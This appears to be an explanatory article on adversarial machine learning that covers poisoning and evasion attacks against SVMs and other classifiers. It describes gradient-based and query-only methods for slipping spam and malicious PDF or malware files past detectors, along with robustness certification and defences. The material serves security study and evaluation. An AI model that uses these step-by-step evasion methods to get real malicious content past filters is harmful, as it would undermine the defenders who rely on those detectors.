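# Poisoning and Evasion Attacks on Classifiers: How Attacks Are Searched For, and How SVMs and Ensembles Hold Up

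## What are poisoning and evasion attacks on a classifier?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, and most classifiers learn their sorting rule from examples. The developers of a spam filter, for instance, collect old emails, mark each one as spam or legitimate, and run a training algorithm that looks for a rule separating the two groups. The filter then applies the rule to new mail.

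A spammer can attack such a filter before or after it is trained. Suppose a trained filter treats the word "cheap" as a sign of spam. Without altering the filter, the spammer can get a message past it by adding words that seldom occur in spam, or by writing "che4p" instead, an example from *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014). Changing an input at test time so that a trained classifier mislabels it is called *evasion*.

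A *poisoning* attack changes the training data so that the classifier learned from it makes errors. For example, many spam filters retrain on the mail they receive. An attacker can send spam containing long runs of ordinary words, which someone then correctly marks as spam. After retraining, the filter counts those words against every message that contains them and starts to block legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues designed this attack against Bayesian spam filters in 2008, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes.

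Both attacks break an assumption of ordinary machine learning, that the training examples and later inputs come from the same source and follow the same statistics. They also give the attacker a search problem, because there are many ways to reword an email or corrupt a data set, and only a few do much damage for little effort.

### Scores, errors and the hinge loss

A classifier receives its input as a list of numbers, the feature vector x. For a spam filter, x might count how often each dictionary word occurs. The classifier computes a real-valued score g(x), called the *discriminant function*, and predicts +1 (malicious) if g(x) is zero or more and −1 (legitimate) if it is negative. In a linear classifier, g(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per feature and b shifts the threshold.

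The *training error* is the share of training examples that the classifier mislabels, and the *test error* is the same share on examples that its developers kept out of training. Neither is convenient to minimise directly, because an error count jumps from one whole number to the next and gives no hint of which way to adjust the weights. Training algorithms therefore minimise a smoother penalty. The one that matters most here is the *hinge loss*, which for an example with true label y is

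max(0, 1 − y·g(x)).

A spam message (y = +1) with a score of 2 has a hinge loss of 0. With a score of 0.4, the loss is 0.6 even though the predicted label is right, because the score is too close to the boundary. With a score of −1, the loss is 2. Poisoning attacks often aim to maximize the hinge loss on clean data.

### The support vector machine

The support vector machine (SVM) was among the most popular classifiers in security applications when researchers began to attack classifiers systematically, and much of the theory grew up around it. An SVM separates two classes with the widest possible margin, the empty strip on either side of the boundary. Real data rarely allow a clean strip, so the *soft-margin* SVM lets some points fall inside it or beyond it, at a price. Training solves this problem, known as the primal:

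minimise over w, b and ξ: ½ w·w + C Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every training point i.

The edges of the strip lie at distance 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, so a small ‖w‖ means a wide margin. The slack ξᵢ measures how much point i violates the margin, and at the solution it equals that point's hinge loss. The constant C sets the relative weight of the two terms, and a large C penalizes violations heavily and makes the strip narrow.

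The same problem has a second form, the dual, with one unknown αᵢ per training point instead of one weight per feature:

minimise over α: ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼyᵢyⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) − Σᵢ αᵢ

subject to Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ = 0 and 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C.

For a linear SVM, K(xᵢ, xⱼ) is simply the product xᵢ·xⱼ. The attraction of the dual is that the data enter only through K, so one can put another similarity function, a *kernel*, in its place and obtain a curved boundary. A standard choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−γ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²), which is close to 1 for neighbouring points and close to 0 for distant ones. Whatever the kernel, the score of a new input is

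g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b.

The values of α sort the training points into three kinds. *Margin support vectors*, with 0 < αᵢ < C, lie exactly on the edge of the strip. *Error vectors*, with αᵢ = C, lie inside the strip or on the wrong side of the boundary. *Reserve points*, with αᵢ = 0, lie beyond the strip on their own side and drop out of the formula for g(x). Deleting every reserve point and retraining would give the same classifier, so a planted point that ends up in reserve has no effect. C also caps the weight that any one training point, planted or genuine, can carry in the score.

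### Ensembles

An *ensemble* combines several classifiers by averaging their scores or counting their votes. People usually use ensembles to improve accuracy, because when the classifiers make different mistakes, the mistakes partly cancel out.

*Bagging* trains each member on a random resample of the training points, drawn with replacement, so some points occur several times and others not at all. In a large training set, any given point, poisoned or not, is absent from about 37 percent of the resamples.

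*Feature bagging*, or the random subspace method, trains each member of an ensemble on a random subset of the features. For example, a spam filter might have a hundred members, each trained on a different half of the dictionary.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

A claim that a classifier is secure means little unless it specifies the attacker. Biggio and colleagues proposed describing the attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. Once these are fixed, finding the best attack is an optimisation problem, which a defender can solve before a real attacker does.

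An attack may be *indiscriminate*, meant to raise the overall error, or *targeted*, meant to change the prediction on chosen inputs. Work on image recognition often uses "targeted" differently, for an attack that forces a particular wrong answer, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit sign. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, calls that an error-specific attack and keeps "targeted" for attacks on chosen inputs, which is clearer.

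Attackers differ in how much they know about the classifier, from everything to almost nothing. In the *white-box* setting, the attacker knows the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained weights. In the *gray-box* setting, the attacker typically knows the features and the type of algorithm but not the data or the weights. The attacker then usually collects similar data and trains a *surrogate classifier*, a stand-in for the target that the attacker can inspect. In the *black-box* setting, the attacker can do little more than submit inputs and read the outputs. Biggio and Roli doubt that anyone ever attacks with no knowledge at all. Someone probing a malware detector, for example, must have some idea of what it measures, because adding code that never runs has no effect on a detector that monitors how programs behave.

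Assuming that the attacker has full knowledge gives the worst case, and a defence that depends on secrecy fails when the secret leaks. Weak attacks have misled researchers. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files, an SVM with an RBF kernel, and their most aggressive evasion strategy succeeded on only 0.025 percent of the malicious files. They supposed that the curved boundary was protecting the detector. Biggio and Roli reply that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for a nonlinear one, and Šrndić and Laskov later used a gradient-based attack to show that such detectors were vulnerable. This is why researchers call for *adaptive attacks*, which an evaluator designs with knowledge of the defence under test.

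An attacker's capability is what they can control or access. Vassilev and colleagues list control over training data, test data, the model and its source code, along with query access, and they treat control over labels separately. An attacker can sometimes add training data without choosing its labels. For example, anyone can submit a file to a service that collects malware samples, but the service's antivirus engines label it. Attackers may also be limited in how they can change features. A malicious program must still work after it is modified, so some tests let the attacker add features but not remove them.

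The *budget* is a numerical limit on the attack, such as the distance a point can be moved or the number of features altered, points added or labels flipped. Biggio and Roli recommend reporting a classifier's performance over a range of budgets. The ranking of classifiers can reverse as the budget grows, because the one with the best accuracy on clean data may also be the first whose accuracy collapses.

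### Measuring the size of a change

Evasion budgets usually limit the distance between the original input x₀ and the altered input x. Four distances are common. Suppose a spammer rewrites a message so that the counts of four dictionary words change from 5, 1, 0 and 2 to 2, 5, 0 and 2. The differences are −3, 4, 0 and 0.

- L0 counts the features that changed: 2.
- L1 adds up the sizes of the changes: 3 + 4 = 7.
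- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance: √(9 + 16) = 5.
- L∞ is the largest single change: 4.

The choice of norm affects how an attacker spreads changes across the features. In images, a limit on L2 or L∞ favours faint changes to every pixel, while a limit on L1 favours large changes to a few. For text, L0 is often the natural measure because it counts the words the spammer has to change. If the features are binary, L0 and L1 are the same, and L∞ equals 1 whenever any feature changes, so it can't limit how many features the attacker changes.

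### One level or two

With these pieces in place, evasion takes a compact form. Writing d for the chosen distance and B for the budget, the attacker must

minimise over x: g(x)

subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ B, with every feature inside its permitted range.

Biggio and colleagues assume that the attacker keeps lowering g(x) past zero, as far as a fixed limit on changes to the input allows. An attacker has reason to do this because a defender can catch inputs that barely cross the line by moving the threshold a little. Other work looks for the smallest change that flips the label, which measures how sensitive a classifier is. A security test needs the version with a fixed limit because it measures how badly the classifier can fail.

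Poisoning looks similar at first. Let T be the clean training set, P the set of points that the attacker adds, and V a clean validation set on which the attacker measures the damage. The attacker must

maximise over P: the loss on V of the classifier with weights w(P)

where w(P) = the weights that minimise the training objective on T and P together.

Poisoning is a *bilevel problem* because the second line is itself an optimisation problem nested inside the first. In evasion, the function g stays fixed while the attacker varies x, but in poisoning every candidate P produces a different classifier. Testing a thousand candidate emails against a trained filter takes a thousand evaluations of the score, whereas naively testing a thousand candidate poisoning points takes a thousand rounds of training.

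For example, a linear SVM trained with C = 10 on two points on a line, a legitimate one at −1 and a malicious one at +1, places its boundary at 0, with g(x) = x. It gives a malicious test point at 0.2 a score of 0.2 and so labels it correctly. An evader who controls that test point only has to move it left by a little more than 0.2 to have it labeled legitimate.

A poisoner cannot move the test point, but may add one training point with the label "legitimate". If the new point is at −2, it becomes a reserve point and the boundary does not move. If it is at −0.5, it replaces the point at −1 on the edge of the margin, the boundary shifts to 0.25, and the test point's score falls to about −0.07, so it is misclassified. If it is at 0, the boundary shifts to 0.5 and the score falls to −0.6.

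Even in this example, poisoning has two difficulties that evading the same classifier does not. The damage is exactly zero everywhere to the left of −1, so a search that starts there cannot tell which direction to move. The set of support vectors also changes as the new point moves. The old legitimate point joins the reserve set, and the α of the malicious training point rises from 0.5 to 2 by the time the new point reaches 0. Using several poisoning points is harder still because the effect of each depends on the others, whereas an evader can work on one input at a time.

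Flipping labels is also a bilevel problem, but the attacker chooses a combination of labels to flip instead of positions for points. An attacker who can flip 10 of 100 labels has about 17 trillion sets to choose from, and each set yields its own classifier.

Evasion can still be difficult. With a curved boundary, g(x) can have many local minima, and a downhill search may settle in a poor one. A decision tree's score changes only in jumps, so it has no slope to follow. To make poisoning more practical, attackers commonly replace the inner training problem with the mathematical conditions that its solution must satisfy, which lets them calculate how the trained weights respond to a small shift of a planted point. Biggio and Roli note that gradient-based poisoning still takes much more computation than gradient-based evasion, because the attacker has to retrain the classifier as the points move.

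Two questions therefore sort the attacks on classifiers: what the attacker changes, and how the attacker looks for the change.

| How the attacker searches | Test features (evasion) | Training points (poisoning) | Training labels (poisoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Descent on g(x) from x₀ | Ascent on the loss of the retrained classifier | Fractional labels, rounded at the end |
| Exact solver | Integer program for the nearest evading input | Program with the training conditions as constraints | Integer program over sets of flips |
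| Greedy or genetic search | Best single change, repeated, or a population of variants | Best candidate from a pool, repeated | Most damaging flip, repeated |
| Queries | Trial inputs sent to the target | Trial points, then a check of the retrained target | Trial flips, then the same check |
| Surrogate | Attack on a stand-in, then transfer | Poison computed on a stand-in | Flips chosen on a stand-in |

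The rows overlap in practice. An attacker who trains a surrogate still has to search it for an attack, often by gradient, and an attacker who can query the target classifier may use the answers to train a surrogate.

### Origins and the current taxonomy

Biggio and Roli trace the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues studied how spammers could defeat linear filters with a few well-chosen changes to their wording. They also proposed the first defence, which was to retrain the filter on simulated attacks. In 2005 Lowd and Meek studied an attacker who learns about the filter by querying it. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues asked more broadly whether machine learning can be secure, and divided attacks into those that corrupt training and those that exploit a trained classifier.

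Researchers then applied both kinds of attack to SVMs. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), by Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov, extended poisoning from simple anomaly detectors to SVMs with kernels. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013, used gradients to evade several widely used types of classifier. At about the same time, Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep neural networks and gave the altered inputs their popular name, adversarial examples.

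The current reference for terminology is the March 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy, AI 100-2. In it, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the stage of learning at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goals are to break a system's availability, integrity or privacy. They call indiscriminate poisoning "availability poisoning" and count evasion, targeted poisoning and *backdoor* poisoning as integrity violations. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds it to any input that the classifier is to mislabel.

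Work by Kearns and Li in 1988 concerned learning from maliciously corrupted examples, which makes it a precursor of poisoning. The taxonomy is therefore misleading when it cites this work as the earliest known evasion.

NIST (2026) released a draft successor on November 9, 2026, with comments open until December 18. The draft shifts the focus to attacks on agentic systems, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on their own.

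## How does gradient descent find an input that evades an SVM?

An attacker who can compute the score g(x) can use gradient descent to lower it within the budget. The gradient ∇g(x) has one entry per feature, giving the rate at which the score changes as that feature increases. A small step opposite to the gradient lowers the score more than a step of the same length in any other direction.

Earlier evasion methods worked only on linear classifiers and on classifiers that enclose one class in a convex region. The attack Biggio and colleagues published in 2013 works on any classifier with a differentiable score, including neural networks and SVMs with the common kernels.

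### The algorithm

The search starts at a malicious sample x₀ and repeats four steps:

1. Compute ∇g at the current point and rescale it to length 1.
2. Move the point by a fixed step size t in the opposite direction.
3. If the new point is further from x₀ than the budget B, project it back onto the edge of the permitted region.
4. Stop if the move lowered the score by less than a small constant ε. Otherwise, return to step 1.

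With a budget of 5 in L2 distance, for example, a point that has moved 6 units from x₀ returns to 5 units along the same line. The search can then continue along the edge of the permitted region. (The paper prints the stopping rule with its sign reversed. Read literally, it would end the search after the first successful step.)

The algorithm continues after g(x) falls below zero and the predicted label changes. A lower score protects the attacker against a small shift of the threshold. It also helps when the attacker works from a surrogate, because the surrogate's boundary lies in a slightly different place from the target's.

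### The gradient for three kernels

Training has already fixed α and b in the SVM's score, Σᵢ αᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b, so x enters only through the kernel, and

∇g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ∇K(xᵢ, x).

For the linear kernel, K = xᵢ·x. Raising one feature of x by a unit raises this product by the value of the same feature in xᵢ, so ∇K = xᵢ. The sum is then Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, the weight vector w. Since w does not depend on x, the best direction is the same everywhere.

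For the polynomial kernel, K = (xᵢ·x + c)ᵖ, and the chain rule gives

∇K = p(xᵢ·x + c)ᵖ⁻¹ xᵢ.

For the RBF kernel, K = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²). The exponent has gradient −2γ(x − xᵢ), and differentiating the exponential multiplies this by K itself:

∇K = −2γ K(xᵢ, x)(x − xᵢ).

Each malicious support vector therefore contributes a step away from itself to the downhill direction, −∇g, and each legitimate one contributes a step toward itself. The factor K gives nearby support vectors much more weight than distant ones, and a larger γ makes a support vector's influence fade faster with distance.

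### Whole numbers and one-way changes

Many features are counts, which change only in whole units, but a gradient step might add 0.3 of a word. The attacker could instead compute the score of every neighbouring input, but that takes many evaluations per step. Biggio and colleagues use the gradient to choose one feature to change. Among the features that the attacker can change in the direction that lowers the score, they pick the one with the largest gradient entry in absolute value. They reject any change that would raise the score, because a whole unit can overshoot a minimum.

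Suppose a linear malware detector counts three keywords in a file and computes

g = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5x₃ + 1.

A malicious file has the keyword counts (3, 1, 0), so its score g is 6. The attacker can add keywords but not remove them, and the detector caps x₂ at 5. The gradient of g is (2, −1, −0.5). Changing x₁ would affect g the most, but the attacker would have to remove that keyword to lower g. The attacker instead adds the second keyword four times, which brings x₂ to its cap and lowers g to 2. Adding the third keyword five times then lowers g to −0.5.

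The evasion takes nine additions, because eight would leave the score at exactly 0, which still counts as malicious. An attacker who could also remove keywords would need only four changes: three removals from x₁ and one addition to x₂. If the defender moved the threshold from 0 to −1, the attacker who can only add keywords would need two more additions to x₃.

### Flat regions and the density term

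Gradient descent on a linear classifier continues until it reaches the budget or the limits of the features, but on a nonlinear one it can get stuck. For example, an RBF SVM with one feature might have a malicious support vector at 0, a legitimate one at 4, a weight of 1 on each, and b = 0. By symmetry, the boundary is at 2 for any value of γ, so a malicious sample at −0.5 has to move 2.5 to the right to reach it.

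With γ = 0.05, the legitimate support vector contributes 0.16 to the right at the starting point and the malicious one contributes 0.05 to the left, so the search moves right and eventually crosses the boundary. With γ = 1, the malicious support vector contributes 0.78 to the left, while the legitimate one is so far away that it contributes only about 0.00000001. The search therefore moves left, making the sample less like the malicious example but no more like the legitimate one. The score falls toward zero but never becomes negative, and the search stops when the slope vanishes.

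Curved classifiers often have flat regions where there are no training data. An attacker with a surrogate has a further reason to avoid them, because two classifiers trained on different samples may disagree wherever neither had any examples. Biggio and colleagues therefore add a term that favours areas with many legitimate samples. The attacker minimises

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h),

where the sum runs over n samples that the classifier labels legitimate. The function k is a bump that is highest at each sample, h controls its width, and the sum estimates how densely legitimate samples populate the area around x. The constant λ sets the weight of this term, and λ = 0 gives the plain attack. Biggio and colleagues call it the *mimicry* term, after attacks that disguise malicious network packets as normal traffic.

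In the example with γ = 1, a bump of exp(−(x − 4)²/20) around the legitimate point, weighted by λ = 10, adds a pull of about 1.6 to the right. This outweighs the pull of 0.78 to the left, so the search now crosses the boundary.

The term makes the path to a given score less direct, so reaching that score usually takes more changes. When few changes are allowed, the search may also miss a nearby evading input in an empty region.

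### Tests on digits and PDF files

Biggio and colleagues first tried the attack on images of handwritten digits from the MNIST data set, where the changes are visible. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, giving 784 features. The target was a linear SVM with C = 1, trained on 100 images to tell 3s from 7s, and the attacker had full knowledge of it. Each step changed the image by 10 grey levels, summed over all pixels. The total change was limited to 5,000 grey levels, about 2.5 percent of the change needed to turn a fully black image white.

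Without the density term, the score fell quickly and the SVM soon labelled the 3 as a 7, though the altered image looked little like a 7. With the density term included (λ = 10), the score fell more slowly, and after 500 steps the image resembled a mixture of the two digits.

The second test was on a detector of malicious PDF files. Biggio and colleagues took 500 malicious files from a public collection and 500 benign files from the web, and split them at random five times into 500 for training and 500 for testing. The features were counts of about 100 keywords that describe a file's internal structure, with each count capped at 100. Removing an object from a PDF tends to break the file, so the attack could only increase counts. Biggio and colleagues varied the maximum number of added keywords from 0 to 50.

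They set each classifier's threshold to flag 0.5 percent of benign files, then measured the share of malicious files the classifier missed. They attacked each classifier with full knowledge of it, and again through surrogates trained on only 100 samples labelled by the target.

| Target | Plain descent (λ = 0) | With the density term (λ = 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Nearly always succeeded within 5 to 10 additions | Succeeded less often for the same budget |
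| RBF SVM | Needed more additions | With full knowledge, succeeded much more often when γ = 1; with a surrogate, no significant gain |
| Neural network | Often stalled after a few steps | Succeeded much more often, with full knowledge or a surrogate |

The linear SVM was easy to evade for every value of C. Because its gradient is constant, the attack raised the most useful keyword count to its cap, then did the same with the next most useful. This works less well when a classifier spreads its weights evenly. Without the density term, attacks through surrogates succeeded only slightly less often than attacks with full knowledge.

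The neural networks looked the most secure under plain descent, but the search had missed evasions that existed. Each network computed a raw score s(x) and passed it through a sigmoid, g = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The gradient of g therefore contains the factor g(1 − g), which is about 0.00005 at s = 10. This factor does not change the gradient's direction, but it makes the improvement from each step so small that the stopping rule ends the search. An attacker could avoid this problem by descending on s instead of g, although sigmoids inside the network can also flatten the score. Adding the density term gave the search a usable gradient, and many of the same networks were then evaded. Later researchers called this kind of false security gradient masking.

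Biggio and colleagues suggest defending classifiers by training them to enclose the legitimate class tightly and treat empty regions as malicious. The attacker would then have to imitate legitimate files closely, which may be impossible for a file that must still carry its attack. A tight boundary would probably also cause more false alarms, since unusual but harmless files fall outside it too.

### Does a narrow kernel protect an SVM?

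The RBF SVM's better showing in the PDF test raises the question of whether a large γ, which means a narrow kernel, is itself a defence. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, varied γ and counted how often descent succeeded within 30 steps. They chose this limit because longer attacks changed the images too visibly. For SVMs that separate the MNIST digits 3 and 4, the results were:

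| γ | Accuracy on clean images | 3 changed to 4 | 4 changed to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.025 | 99.7% | 94.5% | 100% |
| 0.035 | 99.6% | 76.0% | 98.1% |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 53.4% | 82.5% |
| 0.125 | 99.5% | 14.8% | 11.8% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 5.3% | 1.6% |

Raising γ sharply reduced the attack's success rate but barely changed accuracy on clean images. The same attack always succeeded against linear SVMs. Raising γ had a weaker effect on a set of emails, where an increase from 0.2 to 100 cut the success rate for disguising spam from 41.8 to 13.3 percent.

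Han and Rubinstein attribute the drop to the gap between the classes. When opposing support vectors are far apart relative to the width of the kernel, descent gets trapped between them or moves the wrong way, as in the example on a line. They propose that defenders gauge the risk, without running an attack, by computing the share of support vectors that have an opposing support vector within a distance of 2/√γ. A high share usually went with a high success rate, but not always. In one experiment with digits from US postal envelopes, the share was 100 percent but only 25.3 percent of attacks succeeded.

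A narrow kernel can make the search fail without moving the boundary any further away. In the example on a line, the evader needs to move 2.5 units whether γ is 0.05 or 1. Han and Rubinstein give evidence of the same problem in real classifiers. They designed an attack for SVMs with more than two classes, which compute one score per class. The attack follows the gradient of the ratio of the current class's score to the runner-up's. Lowering this ratio brings the two scores closer together, whereas plain descent can lower both without changing their order.

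On SVMs that recognise all ten MNIST digits with γ = 0.5, the new attack raised the success rate from about 24 percent to 100 percent, with changes of about the same size. On the postal digits, it raised the rate from 38.2 to 71.2 percent. It did less well there because the runner-up's score was negative, and lowering the ratio does not always help in that case. The method does not apply to two-class SVMs, where one score is the negative of the other and the ratio never changes, so the low success rates in the table above have not been tested against this stronger attack.

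Later evidence is more favourable to kernel classifiers. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) attacked kernel classifiers and neural networks with modern gradient attacks, including one that adapts its step size. On three datasets of small greyscale images, kernel SVMs kept more of their accuracy under attack than ordinarily trained networks. Narrower kernels again did better.

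The advantage depends on the data and on which models are compared. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, Yadav and colleagues let the attacker change every pixel by up to 40/255 of its range. The RBF SVM kept 16.2 percent accuracy, compared with 20.1 and 28.0 percent for two networks trained on attacked images. A kernel classifier trained with the logistic loss instead of the hinge loss kept 73.4 percent, though it was less accurate than most of the other models on clean images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, kernel classifiers beat simple networks by at most 4 percentage points, and a convolutional network matched or beat the kernel classifiers.

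Yadav and colleagues also checked whether flat gradients had inflated their results. They ran an attack that estimates the slope from the scores of nearby inputs and found no sign of the problem in kernel SVMs. This check can expose misleading gradients, but it cannot rule out every failure of the search, because the attack also moves downhill in small steps. In the example on a line with γ = 1, it would move left, as ordinary descent does.

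### Proving that no evasion exists

When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. A *certificate* rules this out by proving that no change within a stated budget can alter a given prediction.

For a linear SVM with two classes, the exact answer takes one line of arithmetic. If every feature can move by up to δ, the lowest possible score is

g(x₀) − δ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …).

The file in the earlier example has a score of 6 and weights of 2, −1 and −0.5. If each count can move by 1 in either direction, the lowest possible score is 6 − 3.5 = 2.5, so the prediction cannot change. If each can move by 2, the lowest score is −1, and the calculation also gives the evading input, (1, 3, 2).

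Kernels make the problem harder because the same feature appears in the term for every support vector. *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2019) presents SAVer, a tool that computes a range guaranteed to contain every score the attacker could reach. If the whole range is on one side of zero, the prediction is safe, but a range that includes zero is inconclusive.

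The simplest way to compute the range is interval arithmetic, which replaces each feature with its lowest and highest values. It treats each appearance of a feature as independent, so for x between −1 and 1 it puts x − x between −2 and 2, although the answer is always 0. SAVer therefore also writes each feature as a centre plus a symbol, such as 5 + ε₁ with ε₁ between −1 and 1, and carries the symbols through the calculation so that matching terms can cancel. One extra symbol covers the error from approximating nonlinear operations.

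Ranzato and Zanella illustrate the difference with a polynomial SVM that has four support vectors. They take the point (5, 1) and let each feature change by up to 1. Interval analysis bounds the score between −9.23 and 12.74, a range that includes both signs and so can't prove the prediction safe. The symbolic method bounds the score between 0.20 and 3.07, which proves the prediction safe because the score stays positive.

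They then tested the tool on MNIST, leaving out images that the SVMs misclassified. When every pixel could change by up to 0.03 of its range, SAVer certified 100 percent of the test images for an RBF SVM and 96.7 percent for a polynomial one. DeepPoly, a comparable tool for neural networks, certified about 80 percent for a network trained to resist attacks and about 10 percent for an ordinary one. The comparison used only the first 100 test images and allowed only small changes to each pixel. It also doesn't separate the robustness of the classifiers from the precision of the tools, since a network may withstand attacks on images that DeepPoly could not certify.

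SAVer's ranges can still be too wide for nonlinear kernels. To address this, *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach* (2023) replaces the search for the lowest score with a related problem, the Lagrangian dual, whose solution can never exceed that score. A positive solution therefore certifies that the lowest score is also positive.

*Exact Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbors* (Ranzato, Shakeel and Zanella, 2025) presents an exact method for classifiers that label an input by a vote among its closest training examples, which also have curved boundaries. The method certifies every input that is truly safe. For kernel machines, Yadav and colleagues still describe certification as a challenge because the boundaries are irregular, and they instead estimate each input's distance to the boundary with repeated attacks. These estimates can be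 too high, since a better attack might find a shorter way across, but they can't be too low.

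## How can an attacker search without the model's gradient?

Gradient descent needs the formula for g(x), which few attackers have. Their other options depend on what the target returns. If it returns a score for each input, an attacker can raise one feature slightly, note how the score changes, and repeat this for every feature. This estimates the gradient with about one query per feature per step. It fails on decision trees because their scores change only in jumps, so attackers use genetic search instead. If the target returns only labels, an attacker can still find the decision boundary and follow it. An attacker who cannot query the target has to attack a surrogate model, and the result may not work on the target.

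### Cheap evasions from yes/no answers

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) shows how an attacker who sees only labels can evade a linear classifier with an input close to a preferred input x₀, such as the spam message with the best sales pitch. The attacker knows the features and starts with x₀, one malicious input and one legitimate input. The distance from x₀ to an altered input x is the weighted L1 distance Σᵢ aᵢ|xᵢ − x₀ᵢ|, where aᵢ is how undesirable a one-unit change in feature i is to the attacker.

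If the features are continuous, the attacker needs to change only the one with the largest weight relative to its cost, because every other feature lowers the score less for the same money. The search for that feature has four steps:

1. Start at the malicious input and change its features one at a time to match the legitimate input. The label must flip at some point, and the feature that flips it has a non-zero weight.
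2. Adjust that feature by binary search until the point lies just on the legitimate side of the boundary, then move it one unit further in.
3. For every other feature, measure how far it must move to bring the point back to the boundary. A feature that has to move twice as far has half the weight.
4. Choose the feature with the best ratio of weight to cost, and change it in x₀ until the label flips.

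Suppose a detector computes g = 2x₁ − x₂ − 3 and the attacker wants to use the input (4, 1), which scores 4. From step 3, the attacker learns that changing x₁ by one unit affects the score as much as changing x₂ by two. If both are equally hard to change, the attacker lowers x₁ by slightly more than 2, which brings the score below 0. If x₁ is three times as hard to change, lowering it by 2 is as hard as changing x₂ by 6, so the attacker instead raises x₂ by slightly more than 4.

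The number of queries per feature grows only with the logarithm of the precision, and the resulting change to the input is at most 1 + ε times the smallest change that evades the classifier, for any ε the attacker chooses.

Words in an email are either present or absent, so an attacker cannot adjust them gradually to approach the boundary. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given binary feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case. A feature with a tiny weight can change the label only if some combination of the other features brings the score almost exactly to the threshold, and that combination may be very hard to find.

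If every change counts equally, the attacker can still find an evading message that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker starts with a legitimate message and lists the changes that would turn the spam into it. The attacker then shortens the list by dropping any unnecessary change and replacing any two changes with a single new one, until neither is possible. If an evading message with fewer than half as many changes existed, its best change would help evasion more than the two weakest on the list combined, so the attacker could still make a replacement.

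Lowd and Meek tested this on two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. They ran 1,000 attacks for each combination of filter and word list:

| Filter | Words the attacker could use | Median words changed | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common ones | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
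| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common ones | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |

More than half of the attacks came within 17 percent of the fewest word changes possible, and none exceeded that minimum by more than 50 percent. The shorter word list cut the median number of queries at least tenfold and added only a few words to the message. These figures exclude the 16.3 percent of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6 percent against the maximum entropy filter that failed at the first step because no swap of words in the body changed the label.

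### When one class is convex

For continuous features, the method above estimates every weight. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) showed that an attacker doesn't need these estimates. Its search also works on curved boundaries if one of the two classes is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the class stays inside it.

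Suppose the malicious class is convex. The inputs within L1 distance C of x₀ form a diamond with two corners per feature, each reached by changing only that feature. If every corner is malicious, so is everything between them, and any evasion must be farther than C from x₀. If any corner is legitimate, it is an evasion at distance C. Either result narrows the range of possible minimum distances, so the attacker can approach the minimum by binary search. With 100 features and a starting range whose upper end is 1,024 times its lower end, seven rounds of at most 200 queries each get within 10 percent of the minimum distance.

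A convex legitimate class is harder to search because it may touch the diamond between corners. Nelson and colleagues use random sampling in this case, and the number of queries grows roughly as the fifth power of the number of features. For 100 features, the fifth power is already 10 billion, although theorists count this growth rate as efficient.

The choice of distance matters even more. A sphere has no corners to check, and for L2 cost and a convex malicious class, Nelson and colleagues proved that any method guaranteed to come within a factor 1 + ε of the minimum needs, in the worst case, at least

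((1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1))^((D − 2)/2)

queries, where D is the number of features. With 100 features and ε = 0.1, that is more than 10³⁷.

Both papers assume that the attacker can query any point in feature space. In practice the attacker has to submit a real email or file, and one with the required features may be hard to make. Nelson and colleagues also left open whether an efficient search exists for SVMs with kernels, whose classes need not be convex.

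### Walking along the boundary

Attacks on image classifiers usually find an evasion that is close to the original image but not guaranteed to be the closest. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) describes an earlier method of this kind, the Boundary Attack by Brendel and colleagues. The attack starts from an image that the classifier already mislabels, such as one covered in random noise, and moves it toward the original in small random steps. It keeps a step only if the classifier still mislabels the result, so each discarded step wastes a query.

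HopSkipJump uses both kinds of answer to estimate a gradient. At a point x on the boundary, it draws N random directions u₁, …, u_N of length 1 and queries each point x + δu_b, where δ is small. It records φ_b = +1 if the classifier mislabels that point and −1 if not. The estimate is

v = (1/N) Σ_b φ_b u_b.

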